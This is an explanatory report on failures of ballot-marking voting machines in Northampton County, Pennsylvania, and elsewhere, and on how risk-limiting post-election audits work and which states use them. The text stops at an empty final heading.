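Pennsylvania had ordered its counties to buy machines with a paper record that voters could check. The card meets that description, but the same machine prints and counts it, so a fault in the machine may also affect the card. The 2019 error affected only the machines' totals, while the 2023 error affected only the text on the cards.

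### 164 votes out of 55,000 ballots

After the polls closed in 2019, election workers at two wards in Easton noticed that their results showed no votes for Democrat Abe Kassis, a candidate for county judge (WITF, 2019). Kassis knew that at least three people had voted for him: his campaign manager and the manager's parents (Albiges, 2020, *A year ago, voting machines malfunctioned in a pivotal Pa. county*). Across more than 100 precincts, the machines recorded 164 votes for Kassis on 55,000 ballots. County officials asked the state to approve an immediate recount from the cards, and the recount lasted until after 5 a.m. Kassis won by 26,142 votes to 25,137, according to a New York Times article excerpted on Election Law Blog.

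People noticed the error because Kassis's reported total was absurdly low. If the machines had dropped only 5% of his votes, he would have lost by about 300, and no precinct's total would have looked strange.

Published explanations disagree about the cause. The trouble involved cross-filed candidates, who ran on more than one party's line. ES&S said the errors occurred only on ballots cast with the straight-party option, which selects every candidate of one party, Previti (2019) reported. Albiges describes an instruction box on the screen that the system treated as a candidate, so that Republican straight-party votes went to the box. Neither account explains how a Democrat lost more than 99% of his votes, unless nearly all of his supporters voted a straight ticket. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) gives a broader cause that fits the numbers better. The ballot layout had changed to make room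 for cross-filed candidates, and none of the machines accounted for the change when tabulating votes. They printed the voters' choices correctly but recorded them wrongly in the database.

The recount was less independent than the phrase "paper ballots" suggests. Staff scanned the barcodes on different machines instead of reading the text, according to Free Speech For People, a group that campaigns against the ExpressVote XL. This worked because the barcodes were correct and only the first reading of them was wrong. If the machines had printed faulty barcodes, the second scan would have repeated the error. Chris Deluzio, then at the University of Pittsburgh, told Albiges that this was why audits should sample the cards and read the text.

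ES&S took the blame and said pre-election testing should have caught the mistake. A company executive admitted that its staff had told county workers to review the results tapes "but not how to review the tapes". Matthew Munsey, chair of the county's Democratic party, later said the county had relied on a feature that made the machine generate its own test ballots. Nobody would touch the screen in such a test, which may be why it also missed the badly calibrated touchscreens on about 30% of the machines.

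In December the county's election commission voted 4–0 that it had no confidence in ES&S's ability to make the machines work, Previti reported. Only the county council could cancel the contract, and the county kept the machines. Activists sued the state for certifying the model. The case ended in a 2023 settlement that requires counties to report malfunctions. Walker's figures on Pennsylvania's broken machines come from those reports. Walker found no other state with such a rule.

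### Two judges' names swapped

On November 7, 2023, voters decided whether two Superior Court judges, Jack Panella and Victor Stabile, should keep their seats. If a voter chose yes for one and no for the other, the card showed the votes reversed.

An ES&S employee had attached the wrong label to each contest, so the machine printed Panella's name beside the vote on Stabile and Stabile's beside the vote on Panella. The barcode did not depend on those labels, and county and company officials said it recorded what the voter had chosen on the screen (Walker, 2024, *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes*). A voter who chose yes for both judges or no for both would see nothing wrong, because the two printed answers were the same.

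That also explains why testing missed the fault. A county spokeswoman said staff had tested only yes-yes and no-no votes (Walker, 2023, *Voting machines in Northampton County printed ballots with errors*), the two of the four possible combinations that could not reveal it. Charles Dertinger, the county's director of administration, said nobody was looking at the printed cards anyway, because the testers were checking totals (Armchair Lehigh Valley, *In Norco, 'clerical error' reverses votes in ballot printouts*).

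Walker spent nearly 14 hours reviewing the county's test records and found more than 150 items missing. No checklist had a machine's serial number. On one, the inspector had answered "no" to every question, which would mean the machine had failed its tests, but nobody could tell which machine it was. The county has since given each machine its own checklist, and the state now specifies which voting patterns counties have to test.

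### Told to trust the screen

The first calls came from two polling places at about 7:15 a.m., 15 minutes after voting began. The county told poll workers to hand out emergency ballots, and provisional ballots if those ran out. Staff then tested machines, found that the machines had stored the right votes, and put them back into use at about 9:15. They could not fix the text because, Dertinger said, it was "logistically impossible" to reprogram every machine after voting had started.

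The county also went to court, where Judge Abe Kassis heard the case. The cards had saved his own election four years earlier. Kassis let the county keep using the machines, refused to extend voting by an hour, and ordered poll workers to warn each voter about the misprint beforehand. Voters were to rely on the screen, not the printed slip, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *County exec 'livid' at voting machine trouble but confident in accurate count* (2023).

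This was a sensible way to keep people voting, but it removed the reason for having the card. The window is there so voters can check the machine, and officials were asking them to trust the machine even though the card showed something different. The misprint may also have caused some wrong votes. A voter who saw it before anyone explained it could have started again and chosen the opposite answers, making the text look right but the barcode wrong. The ACLU of Pennsylvania (2023), a civil liberties group, urged the county that day to advise people more clearly to vote as they had planned.

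A hand count of the text would have given each judge the other's total. Rep. Ann Flood, a Republican state legislator from the county, recounts in a report on the election that somebody complained after the county's audit that the text report and the barcode report did not match. Swapped labels would be expected to cause a mismatch, but officials could explain it only because voters had complained and staff had tested the machines on election morning. Without that evidence, they would have had two conflicting records from the same machine and no good reason to prefer either.

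### How long the emergency ballots lasted

In about two hours, voters at the county's 156 precincts cast 2,155 emergency ballots and 235 provisional ones, or about 15 per precinct (Armchair Lehigh Valley, *Nearly 2,200 emergency paper ballots cast in Northampton County*). Some polling places still ran out of ballots and used paper of other sizes, which the scanner could not take, so staff had to copy those votes onto new ballots. Workers also flattened thousands of folded ballots (LehighValleyNews.com, *Northampton County adds 2,155 emergency ballots to its vote tally*, 2023). The count turned a school board candidate's four-vote deficit into a 41-vote lead.

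Accounts differ on how many emergency ballots the precincts had. Christopher Commini, who ran the elections office, told county council members that each precinct had received enough for 20% of its registered voters. Rep. Ann Flood puts the figure at 25 per precinct. The county had about 220,500 registered voters in 2020, or roughly 1,400 per precinct, so 20% would average about 280 ballots. A precinct could hardly have used that many in two quiet hours. The lower figure fits the shortages much better, and 25 ballots would last an average precinct a little over three hours at that morning's pace.

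Commini also said state law required the 20%, but the Pennsylvania Department of State says the law sets no number. LehighValleyNews.com reported in *Northampton County committee on election integrity holds first meeting* that, for the 2024 primary, the county raised the supply to 100 ballots or enough for 30% of registered voters, whichever was greater.

The county's Republican committee collected about 100 complaints, some from people who said poll workers had turned them away or told them to return later. The shortages make the complaints plausible, though the committee had an interest in making the failure look bad. The ACLU of Pennsylvania wanted poll workers to offer paper ballots all day to any voter who preferred one. The county probably had too few ballots to do so, and going back to the machines was the only way to keep every polling place open.

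### Carteret County, 2004: nothing to recount

Northampton's cards were a flawed backup, but still much better than none. In 2004, Carteret County, North Carolina, used a single paperless system for early voting, UniLect's Patriot. The manufacturer had said the storage unit could hold 10,500 votes, but the real limit was 3,005. After the unit filled up, the machine continued to let people vote but did not save their votes.

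Newspaper articles archived by VotersUnite, an election watchdog group, put the confirmed loss at 4,438 votes out of 7,537. This figure is better than the one the Associated Press' *Computer Loses More Than 4,000 Early Votes* (2004) gave earlier. That figure, 4,530, is close to the number of early voters minus the machine's limit.

When investigators recreated the conditions of the fault after the election, a warning appeared at 3,016 ballots, but nobody had noticed it during early voting. WRAL reported that UniLect later admitted it had failed to make a software upgrade. Burke County, the only other county in the state with these machines, had the upgrade and lost no votes.

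The race for state agriculture commissioner was decided by 2,287 votes, according to Verified Voting's *Unilect Corporation*, so the missing votes could have changed the winner. Officials knew who had voted but could not recover any of their choices. Five weeks later the state was planning to hold another election in the county, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Voting errors linger five weeks after election*. No audit or recount could have helped, so the only fallback was to ask people to vote again.

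### What a machine-printed card proves

Hardly anyone now defends paperless voting, but people still disagree about whether a card printed by a ballot-marking device is as good as a ballot marked with a pen. *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (2020), by the computer scientists Andrew Appel and Richard DeMillo and the statistician Philip Stark, makes the best-known argument against the card.

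Critics of printed cards argue that a paper record should show what voters wanted when the software is wrong. Voters mark a pen ballot themselves, so any mistake on it is their own. Software prints everything on a card, and only the voter can tell whether it is right. An audit that samples the cards can show that the count matches the paper, but not that the paper matches the voters' choices.

Even a voter who spots an error cannot prove it, which was the problem with Stella Parton's complaint in Nashville. The poll worker can only offer a fresh card. Appel and colleagues want a voting system to be "contestable", meaning that a person who detects a fault can show others convincing evidence of it, and "defensible", meaning that officials can show that a correct result is correct. They argue that ballot-marking devices are neither. If officials concluded that machines had misprinted thousands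 of cards, they would have no correct record to count and might have to run the election again, as in Carteret County.

Removing the barcode would stop the machine from counting something voters can't read, but software would still print the text, so this argument would still apply.

### Do voters read the card?

The value of a paper backup depends on how many voters check it. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock polling place with 241 participants and altered one contest on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% looked at their ballots, and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. More people caught the change when a poll worker asked them to review the printout or when they carried a written list of their choices. The researchers doubted that the improvement would be enough to protect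 a close election.

Researchers at Rice University replied that this combined two questions. In *Voter Verification of Ballot Marking Device Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), Philip Kortum, Michael Byrne and Julie Whitmore found that fewer than one in five participants examined their ballots, but about three quarters of those who did found the altered contest. The cards are therefore readable, and the difficulty is getting people to read them. This is more hopeful, since poll workers can prompt voters to check their cards and counties can change the layout.

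Laboratory volunteers may care less about their votes than real voters do. Audrey Haynes and M.V. Hood of the University of Georgia observed voters in the state's November 2020 election. About half did not visibly check the printed ballot, and only about a fifth looked at it for more than five seconds. The observers could not tell whether voters would have caught an error, but a few seconds is little time to check a ballot with many contests.

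Even if as few voters check their printouts as these studies suggest, they can quickly catch a fault that affects every machine. The 2023 misprint in Northampton was on every machine, and voters caught it within 15 minutes. Suppose 1,500 people voted in that time and one in ten split their votes on the two judges. If 6.6% of those 150 people reported the misprint, the county would have received about ten complaints.

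Voters' complaints are not enough to expose a small error. In the 2019 judge's race, switching a little over 500 votes from Kassis to his opponent would have reversed the result. At the 6.6% reporting rate found in the experiments, about 33 voters would have complained over 13 hours, or one for every five precincts. Poll workers in each of those precincts would have seen one confused voter and issued a replacement card. The experiments therefore support Appel and colleagues on close races and deliberate tampering, while Northampton shows that voters can catch a vendor's large mistake.

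### Why counties buy them anyway

A ballot-marking device, which can read the choices aloud, lets people who are blind or cannot hold a pen vote privately. Federal law requires polling places to have accessible equipment, so a county that moves to pen and paper still needs some of these devices. If only a few people use them, poll workers get little practice running them, and the printed cards stand out among pen-marked ballots, which can threaten those voters' privacy. Having everybody vote on the same machine avoids both problems.

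Machine marking also produces clean ballots. Joseph Kirk, who runs elections in Bartow County, Georgia, said that with the state's touchscreens "there's not a lot of question about the voter's intent", according to WABE's *A last-minute change to Georgia's ballot QR code bill* (2026). Some voters using pens cross out a name or make a stray mark, so a hand recount can change the margin more. Al Schmidt, then a Philadelphia election commissioner, told Albiges that people make more mistakes with a pen. Schmidt later had to explain Northampton's misprint as Pennsylvania's top election official.

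The third advantage is that a blank card works for every ballot style, so a county doesn't have to guess how many of each to print. But the county still needs pre-printed ballots in reserve for when the machines fail, and Northampton did not have enough. Rep. Ann Flood uses this point to argue for pens and scanners, which need no separate emergency stock, as Westchester found three years later.

### New York's court, May 2026

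New York's elections board rejected the ExpressVote XL in January 2021 because the machine could not print the record in every language voters might use and did not let them easily compare the card with the screen. ES&S changed it, and the board approved it in August 2023 by three votes to one. Common Cause New York, a civic group, sued three weeks after Northampton's misprint. A state judge dismissed the case on May 11, 2026 (O'Connor, 2026, *Decision and Order/Judgment*).

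State and federal law require that voters be able to verify their votes privately before casting them. Common Cause argued that the machine counts the barcode, which no voter can read, so reading the text does not verify the vote. It pointed out that probably nobody would have noticed the Northampton error if it had been in the barcode instead of the text.

The board answered that scanners don't read the names on pen-marked ballots either, only the positions of the marks. Douglas Kellner, a commissioner when the board first considered the machine, had said that both kinds of ballot go through a "black box" and that officials must therefore audit the text the voter saw. Common Cause replied that the voter and the scanner read the same filled-in oval on a pen-marked ballot, but read different things on the card.

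Common Cause has the better argument on that point. A voter who uses a pen can check the same mark the machine will count, and a programming error can only cause the machine to misread that mark afterward. But Kellner was right that a good audit of the text would expose a wrong barcode, so the barcode is a manageable risk wherever officials carry out such audits. The audit would not expose a machine that printed the same wrong choice in both the text and the barcode.

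Justice Kimberly O'Connor had to decide whether the board had a rational basis for its approval, not who was right about the technology, and the board's testing reports provided that basis. The judge set Northampton aside as outside the record and noted that New York counties must run their own test decks. An official had gone further, saying that those tests made an error like Northampton's impossible in New York. That is too confident, because Northampton had also tested its machines and missed the fault when nobody tried a split vote or read the card. Monroe County, which includes Rochester, had already chosen the machine for use from 2025 (Monroe County Board of Elections, 2025).

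### Federal rules and Georgia's deadline

The Election Assistance Commission's newest federal guidelines for voting systems, adopted in 2021, require "software independence", meaning that an undetected software error must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. The guidelines allow barcodes and are voluntary unless a state adopts them. ES&S's New York machine was tested against the 2005 version. After Northampton's misprint, Free Speech For People (2023) argued that the machines had breached a federal certification requirement that should have prevented the error.

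President Trump signed an executive order on March 25, 2025, directing the Commission to change the guidelines to bar voting systems from counting votes from barcodes or QR codes, except where voters with disabilities need them. Courts blocked other parts of the order, including a requirement for proof of citizenship on the federal registration form. Barcode counting continued, and Georgia's experience shows how hard it is to end by mandate.

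Georgia's touchscreens print a ballot with a QR code and readable text. Scanners count votes from the code, and officials use the text for audits (AJC, 2026). In 2024 the legislature banned QR codes from the official count as of July 1, 2026. It never provided money for a replacement, and lawmakers and officials could not agree on one (Fortune, 2026). The state paid $107 million for its equipment in 2019.

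On June 4, the Georgia State Election Board (2026) adopted a fallback resolution telling all 159 counties to use emergency paper ballots for voters without disabilities if the legislature did not extend the deadline. The plan would have treated a missed purchasing deadline as a statewide equipment failure, five months before races for governor and the US Senate. Victor Anderson, a Republican state representative, warned that counties might have to count every vote by hand.

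The legislature met in special session and on June 23 delayed the ban until January 1, 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). Republican senators had wanted a full hand recount of the top two races on every ballot. The final law limits this to certain statewide offices, and only when the race is one of the first two on the ballot and the margin is within half a percentage point. It excludes races for Congress. Delaying was safer because the counties had not bought, tested or practiced with anything else.

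In early October, less than two weeks before early voting began, the executive director of Georgia's State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the state's voting machines and prohibit counting by QR code (Groves, 2026, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*). A ban then would have forced counties to make the same unprepared switch that the legislature had just avoided.

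The new law also set up a nine-person committee to recommend a system of hand-marked ballots, preferably printed for each voter at check-in. Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting welcomed hand-marked ballots but was wary of the printers. Lindeman told WABE that many states that print on demand still use pre-printed ballots on election day because it is the last chance to vote. Georgia could adopt hand-marked ballots and still have none to hand out when the printers stop, as happened in Apache County in 2024.

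## Risk-limiting audits: checking a machine count by hand sample

Election workers in Northampton County caught the 2019 error because the total for Abe Kassis was too low to be believed. Risk-limiting audits can catch silent failures that are too small to notice that way. Whether or not anyone suspects a fault, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's.

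### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. The outcome is who won, not the exact totals. With a 5% limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count if the machines named the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) that this holds whatever caused the error, including bugs, broken equipment and deliberate fraud.

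With a 5% risk limit, the chance that the final winner actually lost is usually far below 5%, because most reported outcomes are right to begin with. People sometimes confuse the two figures. An audit changes an outcome only after a full hand count, so an accurate audit cannot turn a right result into a wrong one. When the reported result is right, an unlucky sample only leads to extra counting.

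The course notes *Auditing Elections* define a wrong outcome as one where a full hand count of the paper records would find a different winner. The risk limit therefore does not cover whether those records are complete or show what voters wanted.

Most states use an older method, in which officials hand-count a fixed share of precincts or machines. California, for example, requires 1% of precincts. Suppose a county has 1,000 precincts and a fault has affected 30 of them. A random sample of ten precincts has about a 74% chance of missing all 30. In a landslide, counting ten precincts may be far more than is needed to confirm the result. MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research on these fixed-percentage audits and concluded that state rules for them did not seem to rest on rigorously defended criteria.

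### The procedure, from sealed boxes to the last ballot

Before drawing the sample, officials need evidence that they still have all the paper ballots and that nobody has altered them. They check seals and custody records and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who checked in. Lindeman and Stark warn that without this step an audit "might be mere theater".

Auditors also need the ballot manifest, which lists every batch and its size. The paper recommends checking the manifest's total against the election results and counting the ballots in the batches that the sample touches. Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020) describes a 2018 pilot in California where one difficulty was making the manifest without relying on the voting system. Copying the scanners' ballot counts is easier, but it allows a common-cause failure. If staff never scanned a box, it would be missing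 from both the results and the manifest, and auditors could not draw a ballot from it.

Officials must then publish the machine results before drawing the sample, so that nobody can adjust the numbers after learning which ballots people will examine.

Officials start the draw with a public random event, such as a dice roll. Texas and Georgia both rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026, and a photograph in Walker (2026), *Here’s how we know the election results will be accurate*, shows Pennsylvania officials doing the same in 2022. The digits form a seed, which a published formula turns into as many random-looking numbers as the audit needs. Anyone with the seed and the formula can produce the same list, and nobody could have predicted it before the roll.

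Each number points to one ballot in the manifest. In Lindeman and Stark's example, three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots. Number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch, so a worker opens that batch and counts down to it. In the methods they describe, each ballot goes back into the pool after it is drawn, and a ballot drawn twice counts twice.

A team reads each sampled ballot by hand, under rules for unclear marks that officials set before the audit. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) includes a separate step for ballots that turn out to be missing. The safe approach is to assume that each missing ballot was a vote for the loser. Otherwise, a wrong result could pass the audit because the ballots that would have exposed it were missing.

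After each ballot, or each round of ballots, officials apply a stopping rule: they stop if the evidence is strong enough and draw more ballots if it isn't. They can also go to a full hand count at any time without weakening the guarantee.

### The ballot-polling test

The simplest stopping rule works like an opinion poll of ballots and needs only the reported result from the machines. The best-known version is BRAVO (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012), and its arithmetic can be done on a pocket calculator.

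Let *s* be the winner's reported share of the votes for the top two candidates. A running score, *T*, starts at 1. Each sampled vote for the reported winner multiplies *T* by 2*s*, and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − *s*). Ballots for neither leave it unchanged. The audit stops when *T* reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If there are several losing candidates, each has a separate score against the winner, and all the scores have to reach that threshold.

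Suppose the winner reportedly has 55%, a margin of 10 points. A vote for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1, and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If 100 sampled ballots split 55 to 45, exactly as reported, *T* reaches only 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1.65. At 600 ballots in the same proportion, it is 20.2, and the audit stops. Chance can change *T* a lot along the way. A 60–40 split in the first 100 ballots would give 4.5, and an even split 0.6.

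The threshold of 20 limits the risk of confirming a wrong winner to 5%. The hardest case to detect is an exact tie, in which half the ballots multiply *T* by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so *T* does not grow on average. It then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because if the chance were higher, a gambler who quit at $20 would leave with more than $1 on average and the game would not be fair. If the reported winner actually lost, *T* shrinks on average and the chance is lower still.

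When the result is right, the average number of ballots needed is approximately

[ln(1/risk limit) + ½ ln(2*s*)] ÷ [*s* ln(2*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln(2(1 − *s*))].

The numerator is roughly how far the score has to climb, on a logarithmic scale, and the denominator is how far one ballot moves it on average. With a 5% limit and *s* = 0.55 (a 10-point margin), the result is 3.043 ÷ 0.00501, or about 608 ballots. With *s* = 0.51 (a 2-point margin), it is about 15,000. The number of ballots is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the margin, so one fifth of the margin requires about 25 times as many.

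These figures agree with published ones. Lindeman and Stark expect an audit to need 480 ballots when the winner has 55% of the vote, using a 10% risk limit and a slightly more cautious version of the test. Rescaling that to a 5% limit gives about 625. For a 5-point margin at a 5% limit, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives about 2,400 ballots, and the formula gives 2,415.

The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of ballots cast. Lindeman and Stark calculated that about 97 ballots could have confirmed, at a 10% risk limit, that Barack Obama won California in 2008, out of 13.7 million cast. About 24 of them would have come from Los Angeles County and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined. The BRAVO paper applied the method to 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 and found a median expected sample of 307 ballots per contest.

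The average sample size is a poor basis for planning because an office that draws that many ballots will finish the audit in one round only a little more than half the time. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* suggests drawing two to four times the average for a 90% chance of finishing. At a 2-point margin, that means 30,000 to 60,000 ballots.

### Comparing each ballot with its machine record

If the voting system records how it read each ballot, and staff can match that record to the sheet of paper, an audit can check the machine's readings directly. Workers pull a ballot, read it, and compare their reading with the record.

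A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots than ballot polling because a ballot that matches its machine record is much stronger evidence than a vote for the winner. In a close race, ballot polling has to distinguish a 51–49 split from a 50–50 split, and random samples often vary by more than that. In a comparison audit of a correct count, nearly every ballot matches, so there is little random variation to average out.

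The number of matching ballots an audit needs depends on the reported margin. Suppose the margin is 10% of all ballots. The machine's worst possible error on one ballot is to count a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, which shifts the margin by two votes. If the reported winner did not really win, the machine must therefore have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that 59 random draws all miss those ballots is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. At a 2% margin, the machine must have misread at least 1% of the ballots, and getting the chance below 5% takes 299 draws.

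Lindeman and Stark's stopping rule requires a slightly larger sample because it lets the audit continue when a few ballots don't match. For a 10% limit with no discrepancies, the sample is 4.8 divided by the margin. Rescaling to a 5% limit changes the 4.8 to about 6.2, which gives 62 ballots for a 10-point margin and 311 for a 2-point margin. The table shows both methods at a 5% limit, assuming the reported result is right and every ballot has a vote for one of two candidates.

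| Margin | Ballot polling, average sample | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 150 | 31 |
| 10 points | 608 | 62 |
| 5 points | about 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 | 311 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 623 |
| 0.25 points | about 960,000 | about 2,500 |

Errors that helped the winner increase the required sample. If the machine recorded no vote but the paper shows one for the loser, the count overstated the winner's margin by one vote. At a 10% margin, each such ballot adds 14 ballots to the sample. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner but the paper shows one for the loser, the error is two votes and adds 70 ballots, because a working scanner should almost never give one candidate's vote to another. Errors that hurt the winner reduce the sample, but by less.

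If Northampton's machines had dropped only 5% of Kassis's votes in 2019, they would have reported a plausible but wrong result, with Kassis losing by about 300 out of 55,000 ballots. Under the rule, a comparison audit would start with about 1,130 ballots. About one ballot in 42 would show a vote for Kassis that the machine had not recorded, so the first round would contain around 27 of them. Each would add about 255 ballots to the required sample. The required sample would grow faster than staff could draw ballots, so the county would end up counting everything by hand and finding the right winner.

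Merced County, California, used this method in 2011 to audit two city contests. In the machine count, Stan Thurston won the race for mayor by 194 votes, with 7,120 ballots cast. The voting system could not report its reading of each ballot, so the county photographed them all. A doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to read the images, and this second count found the same winners. The county posted Wang's readings online before the random draw. Four people then supplied two digits each for the seed, and auditors checked 198 ballots by hand. All 198 matched, which confirmed both contests at a 10% risk limit. Ballot polling of the mayor's race at the same limit would have taken about 3,750 draws on average, more than half the number of ballots cast.

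Comparison audits are demanding for election offices. Staff have to keep ballots in a fixed order or mark them, and some places prohibit marking. Publishing a record of each ballot can also threaten secrecy where few people share a ballot style. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) adds that the public can verify a polling audit more easily, but that a comparison audit has a predictable workload and always identifies the ballots that the machine misread. A polling audit can confirm the winner without revealing any scanner errors, so a comparison audit is better for an office that wants to learn which machine to repair.

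Batch comparison is a compromise for systems that report totals only for groups of ballots. Workers hand-count randomly chosen batches in full and compare the results with the machine totals. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts, so this method requires reading many more ballots for similar evidence.

### Newer methods

BRAVO assumes that the reported share is about right. If the reported share is 55% but the winner really got 52%, *T* tends to shrink, and officials would probably have to count every ballot by hand to confirm the correct winner. In this example, *T* tends to grow only if the winner's true share is above about 52.5%. Lindeman and Stark reduce the problem by using a share one point below the reported one, which is why their sample sizes are a little larger.

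ALPHA, which Stark developed later, deals with this more thoroughly. It estimates the winner's share from the ballots drawn so far and uses that estimate to set the multipliers for the next ballot. The guarantee still holds because auditors fix the multipliers before they see that ballot, so the expected multiplier in a tied race is still 1.

SHANGRLA, also by Stark, simplifies the question an audit has to answer. Each ballot scores 1 if it shows a vote for the reported winner, 0 for the loser and ½ for anything else. The reported winner won if the average over all ballots is more than ½. Other kinds of contest reduce to sets of similar averages, so the same statistical test can be used for all of them. This matters most for ranked-choice voting, where even the margin is hard to work out. Lindeman and Stark called auditing these contests a research topic in 2012, and *RAIRE* (2019) supplied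 a practical method.

Other work has reduced the amount of counting. Election offices draw ballots in large rounds, but BRAVO's test is most efficient when auditors check the score after every ballot. *MINERVA* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for rounds that is more efficient than BRAVO. The reduction could be even larger for batch audits. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, but a newer method that converts batch totals into artificial records for single ballots could have needed only about 1,300.

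Few states have adopted these methods. Officials can explain some older methods at a public meeting, an advantage that sample size does not measure.

### Colorado, Georgia and Texas

Colorado was the first state to run the audits statewide, in 2017, according to The Carter Center, which observes elections around the world. That was three years after the legal deadline Lindeman and Stark had reported. The 2026 audit finished by November 19, six days before the deadline for county boards to approve their totals. It found no discrepancies caused by voting system errors, and the state says the same of every audit since 2017, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). These results are good evidence that Colorado's scanners work, but they also mean that officials there have had little practice with the part of the procedure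 that corrects a wrong winner.

Georgia's best-known audit was of the 2020 presidential race, in which Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point out of some 5 million votes. As the table shows, a ballot-polling audit at that margin would need close to a million ballots on average, and several times that for a good chance of finishing in one round. The state instead had every county count all its ballots in that race by hand. Lindeman and Stark call a full hand count the simplest risk-limiting audit, since it is certain to show the correct outcome if the paper and the counting are sound.

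The hand count confirmed that Biden had won and found nearly 6,000 votes missing from the machine totals in four counties. Floyd County had failed to scan roughly 2,600 ballots, and Fayette County had not uploaded a memory card with about 2,750 votes. Both were staff mistakes, and the scanners had correctly read the ballots they were given. The added votes reduced Biden's lead but did not change the result.

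A sample might not have found these votes. If Floyd County had made its manifest from the scanner's records, the unscanned ballots would not have been on it. Comparing check-ins with ballots, as Texas counties do, should have shown the county's gap of 2,600 within days. The tally found the votes because people had to pick up every ballot, which suggests that offices should count the paper and the voters before they sample.

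In 2026 Georgia raised the number of contests it audits after a general election from two to 20, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported that randomly picked state employees rolled the dice for the audit on November 12. County workers then hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported that 99.98% of the votes they checked, across six statewide races and all 14 congressional races, matched the machine count. That leaves about 300 differences in 1.5 million votes checked, many of which could have been hand-counting errors.

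Reading a million ballots to audit 20 contests is a lot of work, and it results from sampling in batches. But it gives Georgia's counties regular practice. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports that all 159 also hand-counted ballots in June, after the primary runoff. A county that does this several times a year is less likely to struggle if it ever has to count a whole race by hand.

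Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit on November 18, 2026, after five years of pilots. The state chose the US Senate race, which Democrat James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Counties also hand-count ballot samples for that race, the race for chief justice of the state supreme court and one local contest (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election*). On November 20, counties were still reviewing ballots.

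### How many states require one

MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* counted seven states that required risk-limiting audits in August 2026, and 36 that required traditional ones. Colorado, Georgia, Rhode Island and Texas require risk-limiting audits by law. Ohio, Oregon and Washington require a traditional audit but let officials do a risk-limiting one instead.

Other counts are higher. The Election Assistance Commission (2026) reported in a corrected survey of state rules for 2024 that 24% of states, or about nine of those that answered, required risk-limiting audits. The Texas Secretary of State says 16 other states conduct similar audits. Much of the difference comes from whether a count includes states that only allow the audits or run pilots. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists those states separately from the ones that require audits. A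 bill that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) considered in the spring would require the audits for state elections from 2027.

### Close races and budgets

Officials hesitate to use risk-limiting audits mainly because close races can be expensive to audit, which is a fair objection. Landslides are cheap to audit, but a close race, where a small fault could change the winner, may require counting most of the ballots. An election office also can't know the cost in advance, because it depends on the margin and the luck of the sample. A county with a fixed budget and a certification deadline may find that hard to accept.

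Comparison audits overcome much of this objection. At Georgia's 2020 margin, about 2,500 ballots would have been enough if every one matched its machine record. Some would not have matched, because people make faint or ambiguous marks, and at so small a margin each mismatch would have added several hundred ballots to the sample. The total would probably still have been far below 5 million. A state that cannot match ballots to records has to count many more by hand, and buying scanners that keep such records may be cheaper over several close elections.

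No sampling method saves much work in the closest races, and states often require a recount at such margins anyway. A sensible rule would send those races straight to a full hand count and use samples for the rest.

### Paper that is missing or that nobody checked

An audit depends on the paper ballots being complete and correct. If someone removes a box of ballots and its line in the manifest, every remaining ballot may still match its record. The same is true if a voter's card was printed wrong, which was the dispute over Northampton's machines. In either case, the audit can still show that the machines counted the existing paper correctly, but it can no longer limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner.

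Such audits are still useful, because most of the documented faults in this field were errors in reading or adding up votes, or ballots that staff left out of the count. An audit of Northampton's 2019 cards would have exposed the missing votes at once. If the reported count was 25,137 for the opponent and 164 for Kassis, the first card for Kassis would have multiplied *T* by about 0.013, and more than half of the cards were for Kassis.

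The objection has force when officials describe an audit as proof that an election was right overall. Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, said the 2026 audit gave voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure", according to Focal News. But Georgia's auditors read text that a touchscreen had printed, so the mathematics covers only what happened after printing. The audit justified a narrower claim, that the scanners' totals matched the paper closely enough to name the right winners. Sampling an AI system's decisions has the same limitation if the system wrote the only record of a case.

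### Audits in name only

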